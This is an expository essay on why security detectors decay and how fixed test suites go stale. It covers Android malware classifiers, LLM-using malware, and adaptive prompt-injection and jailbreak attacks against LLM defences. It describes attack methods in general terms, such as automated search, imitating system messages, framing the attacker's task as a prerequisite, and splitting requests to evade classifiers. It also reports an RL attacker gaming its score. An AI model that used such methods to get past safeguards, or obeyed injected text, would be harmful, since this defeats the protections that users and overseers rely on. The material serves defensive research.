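A signature is a pattern that identifies a known malicious file, such as a particular run of bytes. Checking for one is quick and rarely flags a harmless program, but analysts have to obtain the malware before they can write a signature for it. Malware authors can also repack a program by compressing or encrypting it, which changes the stored file but not what the program does when it runs. Polymorphic malware changes its appearance from copy to copy, so a signature for one copy may not match the next. Arete, an incident-response firm, dates the first examples to the early 1990s and says they typically altered their disguise or encryption without adding new functions.

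A behavioural detector watches what a program does when it runs. Ransomware has to overwrite its victim's files to make them unreadable, however often its author repacks it. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that some features of a program are harder than others to change without breaking it. The actions that an attack depends on are probably among the hardest. But backup programs also handle many files, so a behavioural detector can raise false alarms about them. The detector may also react only after the ransomware has encrypted some files.

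A learned classifier weighs many features and can catch a new program if it resembles known malware. Drebin, a research classifier for Android apps, uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Like the office mail filter, it adds up weights, but it can use over two million features instead of four words.

### Checking malware before releasing it

VirusTotal, a public website, runs any file that a visitor uploads through dozens of antivirus products and shows which of them flag it. Malware authors can use such scanners to check their own work. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites earlier research which found that they often submit early versions to public detection tools.

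A malware author who checks versions against a detector learns nothing directly about how it works, but can still choose which version to release. Suppose the detector catches 95% of the versions that the author writes. If the author checks 40 versions, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes. The author then releases that one and discards the others. The detector still catches 95% of what the author writes, but it misses the version that victims receive. A company can therefore leak its detector's specification just by letting people see the verdicts.

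VirusTotal also helps defenders because it shares uploaded files with security companies, so a malware author who uses it may be giving them an early copy. Some criminals have run private scanners that promise not to share anything. In 2018, a US court convicted an operator of one, Scan4You.

### How random splits hide the decay

By the late 2010s, researchers were reporting malware classifiers with F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged programs that are malware, with recall (*R*), the share of malware that the classifier flags:

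F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two kinds of bias had inflated such scores. They collected 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, including 12,735 that were malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four VirusTotal products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three.

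Temporal bias arises when a classifier is trained on apps newer than those it is tested on. Researchers commonly split their data at random into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split usually puts a member of every family in the training set. A detector in use has to deal with families that appear after its training ends. Fawcett found the same fault in random splits of spam.

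The team tested Drebin and another classifier, MaMaDroid, which uses the order in which an app's functions call one another. Malware made up 10% of the apps in both training and testing.

| Data used | Drebin's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split into ten parts | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless apps and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
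| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. When harmless apps and malware come from different periods, the classifier can score well by telling new apps from old ones, for instance by detecting a system function that Android added after the malware was written.

Spatial bias arises when the test has an unrealistic proportion of malware. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 10% of harmless apps. In a test with 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, it flags 90 of each, so its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.64. With 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, the same detector flags 810 malicious apps and 10 harmless ones, and its F1 rises to 0.94.

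Pendlebury and colleagues put the share of malware among Android apps at about 10%, based on estimates from 6% to 18.8%. MaMaDroid's published F1 score of up to 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware. When the team trained it on 2014 data with 90% malware, it scored 0.96 on later apps if 90% of them were malware, but 0.30 if 10% were. A test set with an unrealistic share of malware can therefore hide nearly all of a detector's decline over time, even when the detector is trained on older apps and tested on newer ones.

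The team set three conditions for a fair test. All training apps must be older than all test apps, the harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from that same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. They summarised the results with a measure called area under time (AUT). If *f*(*k*) is the detector's score in month *k* and the test lasts *N* months, then

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2

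AUT measures a detector's overall performance across a period, but not whether it got worse during that period. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7, the same as one that scores 0.7 every month. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning classifier that used Drebin's features. MaMaDroid had the lowest AUT of the three, although its best published scores were the highest.

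### Four years without an update

An extended version of the study (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps and continued the test to the end of 2018, again training on 2014 data. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016, and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. With a random split of the same apps, its F1 was 0.85. The deep-learning classifier did better than Drebin in 2016, but its advantage disappeared over the longer period.

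The decline was uneven. Drebin held at about 0.74 for the first nine months, fell to 0.31 in early 2017, recovered to 0.55 by the third quarter of 2018 and then dropped to 0.14. Unlike the worst case, the average result can recover, perhaps because older kinds of malware come back into circulation.

Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 harmless ones. To reduce the misses, the team raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 55%, which makes the classifier more likely to flag an app. Drebin then missed 10,409 malicious apps but wrongly flagged 12,053 harmless ones, and its AUT for F1 rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

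### What retraining recovers

Retraining helped far more. Kan and colleagues compared several policies in which people label some or all of each month's new apps and the classifier trains on them. When only some apps were to be labelled, they chose the ones the classifier was least sure about, which is called active learning.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Apps labelled in four years | Drebin's AUT | Deep-learning AUT |
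| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave nearly half the benefit of labelling all of them. That is about 42 apps a month, or half a day's work at the rate of 80 a day that Kan and colleagues cite for an average company. Labelling everything would take more than 50 working days each month. (A real app store receives many more apps than this sample, so 1% of them would also take longer.)

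The team also let the classifiers set aside apps they classified with low confidence for later manual review. Drebin set aside 29,391 apps, but its AUT rose only to 0.54, so a company would do much better to spend that effort labelling apps for retraining.

On these figures, the lag premise is much more accurate for a detector that is never updated than for one retrained every month. But the experiments make retraining look more effective than it would be in practice, because they supply correct labels immediately. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, since products sometimes recognise a malicious app only long after it appears. A defender who retrains each month on the labels available at the time will therefore include some malware labelled as harmless. Active learning asks people to label the apps that the classifier is unsure about,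 so a determined attacker could avoid this review with malware that the classifier confidently considers harmless.

### Deciding when to retrain

Some defenders retrain on a schedule, while others wait for signs of concept drift, meaning changes in the data that make a model out of date. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares these policies in 400 experiments. The model was never retrained in 80 of them, was retrained periodically in another 80, and was retrained in the other 240 only when one of three automatic detectors found drift. Waiting for drift gave much higher accuracy than never retraining, and only slightly lower accuracy than retraining on a schedule. A company that finds retraining expensive could therefore do it less often without losing much accuracy.

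The most common kind of drift detector measures the model's error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) explains that this has limited use for malware because the true labels arrive so late. Other drift detectors measure changes in the programs, which requires no labels. They may miss malware that closely imitates ordinary software, since a few more ordinary-looking programs hardly change the overall distribution.

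Later researchers have adopted the fairer way of testing. *DRMD* (2025) uses the same three conditions and AUT to evaluate a system that decides whether to classify each program, set it aside or ask for a label. But it doesn't repeat the original experiments, and the extended study comes from largely the same team as the first one.

### Whether attackers caused the decay

*Trident* attributes drift in malware to a "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. Kan and colleagues also attribute it to changes in operating systems. Android adds and retires functions, and both honest and malicious developers adopt new tools. A classifier trained in 2014 would therefore lose some accuracy by 2018 even if no malware author had ever tried to evade a classifier.

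Kan and colleagues also tested classifiers for Windows programs and PDF files and found much less drift. The Windows classifier had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and the PDF classifier 0.97 over ten weeks. They link this to Windows changing more slowly than Android and to the stable format of PDFs. Windows malware writers have plenty of reason to evade detection, so if their evasion were the main cause of decay, one might expect the Windows classifier to have decayed as much as Drebin.

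The comparison is weak, however. Ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear. Programs counted as malware in the Windows data only if at least 40 products flagged them, compared with four for the Android apps, so the Windows data leaves out malware that many products miss. The Windows classifier got worse at the start of 2018, which Kan and colleagues take as a sign of drift. But the people who compiled the data had deliberately added harder malware for that year, so the drop may partly reflect that choice.

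Drebin's errors don't settle the question either. It missed more and more malware while its performance on harmless apps stayed fairly steady. This could have happened because malware authors were changing their apps to escape, or because of ordinary software change. Ordinary change can introduce new features, and a classifier that adds up weights has no weight for a feature that wasn't in its training data. If most of its training apps were harmless, it will probably treat an unfamiliar app as harmless too.

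Drebin was a research project, so there is also little reason to think that anyone was trying to evade it. Malware authors were probably studying commercial products, and the changes they made to evade those may also have made Drebin less accurate. The measured decay therefore shows how quickly a detector loses accuracy while attackers are targeting other detectors. A detector could fail immediately against an attacker who had studied it, as the ordinary spam filter did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation. Pendlebury and colleagues call deliberate evasion "an artificially induced worst-case concept drift scenario" and leave it to other research.

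The labels may also miss some of the most successful malware. If a malware author keeps revising an app until no product on a scanner flags it, and none flags it later, the study labels the app harmless. It would then count a classifier's correct detection of that app as a false positive.

### Antivirus tests

Independent laboratories that test commercial products refresh their samples to keep up with new malware. AV-TEST, in Germany, uses widespread malware from the previous few weeks and attacks too new for most products to recognise. AV-Comparatives, in Austria, uses malicious web addresses that are active at the time of the test. Both also check for false alarms. A vendor can't pass by adding signatures for last year's samples, although each laboratory can test only with malware it has found.

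Vendors can still tune a product to the test. In 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew that year's certifications from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. They had found that the versions it submitted had Bitdefender's detection engine switched on by default, while the versions most customers received had it switched off. Testing with new malware samples would not have exposed this, because the vendor had changed the product under test. The laboratories could catch it only by also examining the product that the public received.

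### Malware that uses language models

A language model could in principle rewrite a program more thoroughly than older polymorphic malware, which mostly changed its disguise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes five malware families that contain prompts or call AI tools. The group had seen three of them in real operations.

| Malware | Use of AI | Status in November 2025 |
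| --- | --- | --- |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains prompts meant to mislead AI-based security tools | In operation |
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write scripts to search, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Has a model write commands that collect documents | In operation |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for passwords and keys | In operation |

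PROMPTFLUX is the only one of the five whose main purpose is to alter itself. One version instructs Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour, which would quickly make any signature useless. But in the code that Google examined, the author had disabled the function that installs the new version, and the program couldn't yet compromise a victim's device. A Russian state-backed group did use PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and Google calls this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. But PROMPTSTEAL used the model to write commands, not to rewrite itself.

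By May 2026, the group's next full list of AI-assisted disguises had four entries. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes such work as "often experimental" and still classes only PROMPTFLUX as changing its own code dynamically. Two others, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, reached Ukrainian organisations in real attacks. They contain harmless-looking filler that a language model wrote, apparently before the attackers released them, and they do not alter themselves as they run. In CANFAIL, the model left comments explaining that parts of the code were unused, which helped analysts recognise the filler.

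Malware that rewrites its own code still has to steal or encrypt something, so behavioural detectors may still catch it. If it asks an outside model for help, it also depends on a provider that can cut it off. Google, for example, disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. QUIETVAULT is less dependent on any one provider because it uses whatever AI tools it finds on the victim's machine. Google's lists may not include every self-altering program, because Google can see requests to Gemini more easily than requests to other companies' models, and malware that carried its own model would send no requests at all.

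## Whether known jailbreaks and prompt injections predict new ones

Researchers have tested how well defences for language models work against attackers who have studied those defences, which Drebin's decline doesn't show. Their results bear on the incompleteness premise, that a specification covers only some of the methods open to attackers. If a collection of known attacks covered the important methods, a defence that stopped nearly all the attacks in it would stop most new ones too.

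### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In a study released in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security in 2026, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences from four families. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

| Family | How it works | Defences attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Extra instructions tell the model what to trust or refuse | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
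| Training | Developers fine-tune the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | The system runs a hidden check that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON |

Every attack repeated the same steps. It proposed hostile text, scored the result, and used the most promising versions to propose more. The gradient attack used the model's internals to work out which fragments of text to change. The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write hostile text by rewarding it when the text worked. The search attack kept a pool of attempts and had a language model rewrite the best ones, using up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth kind of attack relied on people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000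 in prizes.

The researchers tested each of the 12 defences with the attacks they thought most likely to work on it, rather than running all four on every defence. They checked the successes by hand because one reinforcement-learning attacker had learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which didn't show that the defence had failed.

### Scores on old attacks and new ones

The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses simulated chat, travel and office tools, and some of the data it reads contains an injection. The table compares one of AgentDojo's built-in static attacks with the search attack, with the assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

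| Defence | ASR, static attack | ASR, search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The defences that did better against the old static attack mostly did a little better against search as well, but nobody could have predicted the search scores from the static ones. PIGuard held up best, though an assistant guarded by it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an unguarded one. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay as resistant if someone tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

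The gap was wider on MetaSecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 that its developers had fine-tuned to resist injections. Its reported attack success rate was 2%, but search succeeded in 96% of cases. The static attack succeeded in 1% of cases when Spotlighting was added to MetaSecAlign and in 4% when Prompt Sandwiching was added, while search succeeded in 99% with either defence.

GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, is the clearest case. The static attack never worked on the model alone or with any of the seven add-on defences in the table. Search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence.

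The remaining defences, which the researchers tested on other benchmarks, did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack got past RPO in 98% of cases, and past Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case. In an earlier, separate study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) also got past all eight defences they tried, with an attack success rate above 50% against each.

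### Why training on old attacks didn't carry over

Developers who train a model on example attacks hope it will learn to resist attacks in general. The reinforcement-learning attacker defeated such models mostly by imitating messages from the system, which the training had evidently not taught them to distrust.

Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered pictures gave little protection against stronger attacks. Training gave real protection only when developers searched for damaging alterations during training, and only against the kinds of alteration they searched. In terms of the two formulas, training on a list of old attacks minimizes average loss on that list, with no max over *T*(*x*). Self-play is one way to include an adaptive attacker in training.

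Data Sentinel had a minimax objective, and it failed too. It asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to return the key. The attacker's early attempts were simple and failed. Midway through its training, the attacker found a few that partly worked, and it refined them until the detector returned the key and the assistant did the attacker's task, with over 80% accuracy. The successful text redefined the assistant's job. The developers' search for the worst attack had apparently missed this one.

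Some defences failed because an effective injection needn't look hostile. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data so that the model keeps following it. The search attack got round this by presenting the attacker's task as something the assistant had to do first to fulfil the request. Many of the injections that got past filters read like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real ones.

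Attackers could often beat the defence without knowing how it worked, although knowing helped. The defence, MELON, runs the assistant twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes any of the same actions both times. On Llama 3.3, a search-based attack beat MELON in 76% of cases with no information about its design, and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

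### People against automated search

People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the same scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. People succeeded in all 29 and search in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because it counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, and each one could have hundreds of contestants, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and search did better than the other two.

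In 2025, one automated run was about as good as a strong individual, and a crowd was better than either. The crowd is probably the right comparison for a chatbot open to the public.

A defence can fail by this measure and still make attackers work much harder. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of contest submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But on four of six models, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it, perhaps because contestants reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version.

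### Attackers with ample resources

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how many resources that would take. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power. When they used search to attack a filter, they also gave it the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing the office assistant would not see.

The scores also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly used whatever benchmark each developer had used. RPO's 98% and PIGuard's 71% therefore measure different things. The researchers left out defences in which the assistant plans its actions before reading any untrusted data, because most of the injections in their tests could not affect such a plan. They expect that attacks with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini in nearly every scenario, but they didn't test this.

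They still think filters are worth having, since a filter is easy to install and stops unsophisticated attackers. For example, a filter would help protect an office whose attackers mostly copy old injections from the internet.

### What further attempts are worth

An attacker with little computing power can still send an attack, see the result and try again. *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this by having one language model attack another in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defender starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests.

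| Rounds allowed | ASR across all contests |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

For individual defenders, the attack success rate rose from 0–1% on the first attempt to 7.9–16.8% after 15 rounds, though the conference abstract gives the final range as 8.3–19.0%. The rate was still rising when the contests stopped.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. If every round had the same independent 0.3% chance of success, 15 rounds would give an ASR of less than 5%. The researchers also ran a control on three scenarios, in which only some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the replies. With 15 attempts each, those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none of 36.

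The study also tested whether attacks that had beaten one model would work on others, by replaying 62 successful input sequences, unchanged, on all three models. They worked 67% of the time on the model they had first beaten and 12% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, whereas those that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A test suite made from old attacks may therefore be quite informative about one model and nearly useless for another.

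Fixing a known weakness had similarly narrow effects. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes adding one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. In two scenarios where attackers had been claiming authority they didn't have, their wins fell from 23 of 90 contests to none, though they still had 15 rounds to adapt. In a password-leaking scenario, they won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change. So a prompting defence can work well against the method it targets, at least for 15 rounds with a language model as the attacker.

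Most pairs of models met only five times in each scenario, so the figures for single scenarios are rough. The attackers may also have refused to write some attacks that a person would have tried.

### Layered classifiers

The best evidence that a defence can hold up comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model uses this list to generate many example conversations, some in the style of known jailbreaks. Classifiers trained on these examples then check users' messages and Claude's replies.

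Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype defence for Claude, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. Adding a revised version to Claude cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

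In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers after a successful jailbreak. Remembering earlier attempts seems to help the defender. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attack success rate in three scenarios fell from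 57% to 31% when the defender could remember previous rounds.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next defence. Attackers had learned to split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have Claude disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The researchers replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with a classifier that reads both together. This took more compute, so in the final version a probe that needs very little compute monitors Claude's internal activity in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier.

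Paid testers attacked four versions. In the table, a break is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
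| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final version withstood about 1,736 hours of work, and its one high-risk break took 30 hours to find. It is harder to tell whether it is more secure than the other versions, because even if it were no better than the first, testers would have had a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk break in 198,000 attempts, against an expected 3.7. The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence of security than they look, because experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version using automated tools and considerable effort.

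These results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues, partly because Anthropic used a stricter definition of a break. In the public contest, 339 people got past the first question but only four got past the eighth, so someone who needed just one answer would have found the system far easier to beat.

Jailbreakers may also have limited freedom to change their methods. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74% right. When they wrapped the questions in two disguises that attackers had used, its score fell to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may therefore produce worse instructions, much as a malware author can break a program by disguising it. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower accuracy less.

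The narrow subject probably helps too, since few honest users need detailed answers about nerve agents. Hacking is harder to filter, because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google now uses probes to detect such misuse. The probes greatly reduce the cost of monitoring, but the researchers acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

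AI companies have kept paying people to look for ways past their defences. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* records that in May 2025 the company moved its testers to an invitation-only programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or forums. Jailbreakers don't report themselves, so these reports may be the closest thing Anthropic has to email users marking messages as spam.

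OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get GPT‑5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The higher reward may mean jailbreaks had become harder to find, or just that OpenAI wanted more people to look for them.

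## How a fixed test suite goes stale and what it can still show

AI companies pay for new jailbreaks partly because old ones soon stop being useful tests. A fixed test suite is a collection of attacks written before anyone examines the defence under test. It goes stale when it no longer predicts how well a defence protects against current attackers.

### Five causes of staleness

A suite can go stale for at least five reasons, which leave different signs and need different remedies.

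| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test items enter the training data | A model writes out items that nobody has shown it | Keep new items private and replace leaked ones |
| Developers tune a defence to the suite | The score drops on reworded items or items from another source | Test on material the developers didn't use |
| Every system reaches the ceiling | The best scores are near the maximum and too close to tell apart | Add harder items or retire the suite |
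| Attackers move to new methods | Recent attacks succeed much more often than the suite's attacks | Collect new attacks |
| The protected systems change | The same defence scores differently after a software update | Update the targets and label each version |

Only two causes of staleness are responses to a specification. Developers tune their defences to the test suite, and attackers devise new methods to beat those defences. Leaked tests, scores reaching the maximum and software updates would make a suite stale even if nobody were trying to get round anything.

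*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports clear evidence of a leak. The researchers gave four public models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and copied a spelling mistake. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This adjustment is harsh because the model might have solved some of those items without the leak.

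Like these benchmarks of ability, a public list of jailbreaks can enter training data. A model trained on a jailbreak may learn to refuse it, which gives some protection even though developers can no longer use that jailbreak as a test item.

Tuning can happen without anyone intending it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes detectors of malicious prompts that were trained on 18 datasets and scored by how reliably they ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones. They scored 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on test prompts from the datasets they were trained on than on prompts from a dataset they had never seen. The detectors had partly learned features peculiar to each dataset.

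Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, the amount the gap might vary by chance. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), so a gap of half a standard error gives 0.78 and a gap of two gives 0.02. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation. The share with high saturation was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those over five, but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant.

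The count depends on how one estimates the error. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with 400 items as if it had 20, so that very large tests don't dominate. With the ordinary formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order was similar. The researchers point out that a ceiling can also be good news. If every mail filter stops every message in an old collection of spam, the collection can't help an office choose a filter, but spammers can no longer use those messages.

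The gap that Nasr and colleagues found between static and adaptive scores is a sign that attackers have moved beyond the attacks in a fixed test suite. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a possible reason for the gap. A recent classification sorts prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs the text. The usual benchmarks for AI agents cover only two to four of these classes, and attackers facing live defences use a noticeably different mix.

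Changes to the protected systems are easier to overlook. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, warns that updates to its websites, code or system images can affect scores. It therefore gives each release a fixed label and advises comparing results only within a release.

### A price index for security

Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index. To measure inflation, statisticians price a basket of goods that represents what people buy, and they change the basket as habits change. A security benchmark would hold a representative set of tasks, and its owners would replace tasks as companies patched their software and new kinds of flaw appeared. The researchers cite as a warning a 1990s intrusion-detection dataset that remained in use for over a decade, although it was obsolete within two years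 of release.

The researchers suggest several ways to get tasks for the basket. Organisers could hold a competition every few months with fresh challenges, or generate tasks from public catalogues of software flaws. They could test agents on systems that are in use, as bug bounties do, but such tests are hard to repeat and might cause damage. Agents could also find flaws in current software and turn them into tasks for other agents, but the agent writing the test and the agent taking it may miss the same kinds of flaw. The researchers think it may be most practical to combine a stable set of tasks for comparison over time with a live set for current threats.

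The analogy with a price index is limited because statisticians can survey what households buy, but nobody has a full record of attacks, since victims don't notice or report every one. A price index is also an average, and attackers don't choose their methods in fixed proportions. Suppose a basket holds ten kinds of attack with equal weight, and a defence stops 99% of nine kinds and none of the tenth. The defence scores 89%, but an attacker who finds the gap will use only the tenth kind. The benchmark's owners should therefore publish the score for the worst category along with the average.

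### Hidden, refreshed and generated tests

The organisers of a hidden test set keep the items private and tell developers only the scores. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this closes just one of five routes by which answers reach a model. A model may still have read the documents the items were written from, or learned how an event turned out after the question about it was written. It may have practised on many items with the same pattern. An agent may also look the answer up during the test, for instance on the web or in a file the testers forgot to remove.

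Organisers can block some lookups by isolating the agent and reading the record of what it did. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest planting random values, called canaries, where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary appears in an agent's work, the agent has looked there, and nobody should trust its score. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly than public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private.

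Organisers can instead replace the items on a schedule. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public prompt-injection competition with $40,000 in prizes, which the organisers planned to repeat every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, and then in April, June, July and August, so the organisers have held rounds more often than planned.

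Generating test items automatically takes less human work. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates a 2024 collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. A program searches 16 policy and government sources for rules about concrete harms, and adds a category when a rule fits no existing one. A language model then writes eight requests per category, each in the style of a different invented person. A larger model criticises them, the first model rewrites them, and five per category go into the benchmark. The program also makes versions that begin with an appeal to authority, and translates the requests into three other languages.

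One run added 21 categories to the original 314, including the theft of AI models. But the only jailbreak technique so far is the appeal to authority, so the update covers new harms better than new ways of attacking. The same small model also writes the requests and judges the answers, which is the kind of circularity that worried Abdelnabi and colleagues. *SSP-Bench* (2026) suggests a useful check on generated tests, which is whether two independently generated sets rank the models in much the same order.

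### A benchmark that evolves against the system

*MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the attacks change in response to the system under test. It tests whether users can jailbreak AI agents that operate a phone, using 520 tasks on a simulated phone with 28 apps. A program compares the phone's state before and after each task to check whether the harm occurred.

Explicit tasks state the harmful aim openly. In implicit tasks, the instruction looks innocent and the harmful content is somewhere else, such as the clipboard. Across 20 combinations of model and agent software, agents refused 26.8% of the explicit tasks but only 6.6% of the implicit ones. Attacks still succeeded slightly less often on implicit tasks (56.4% against 59.8%), because agents often began the harmful task without finishing it.

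The attacks evolve in stages:

- The system tries each task as written, and sorts the failures into refusals and cases where the agent tried but couldn't do it.
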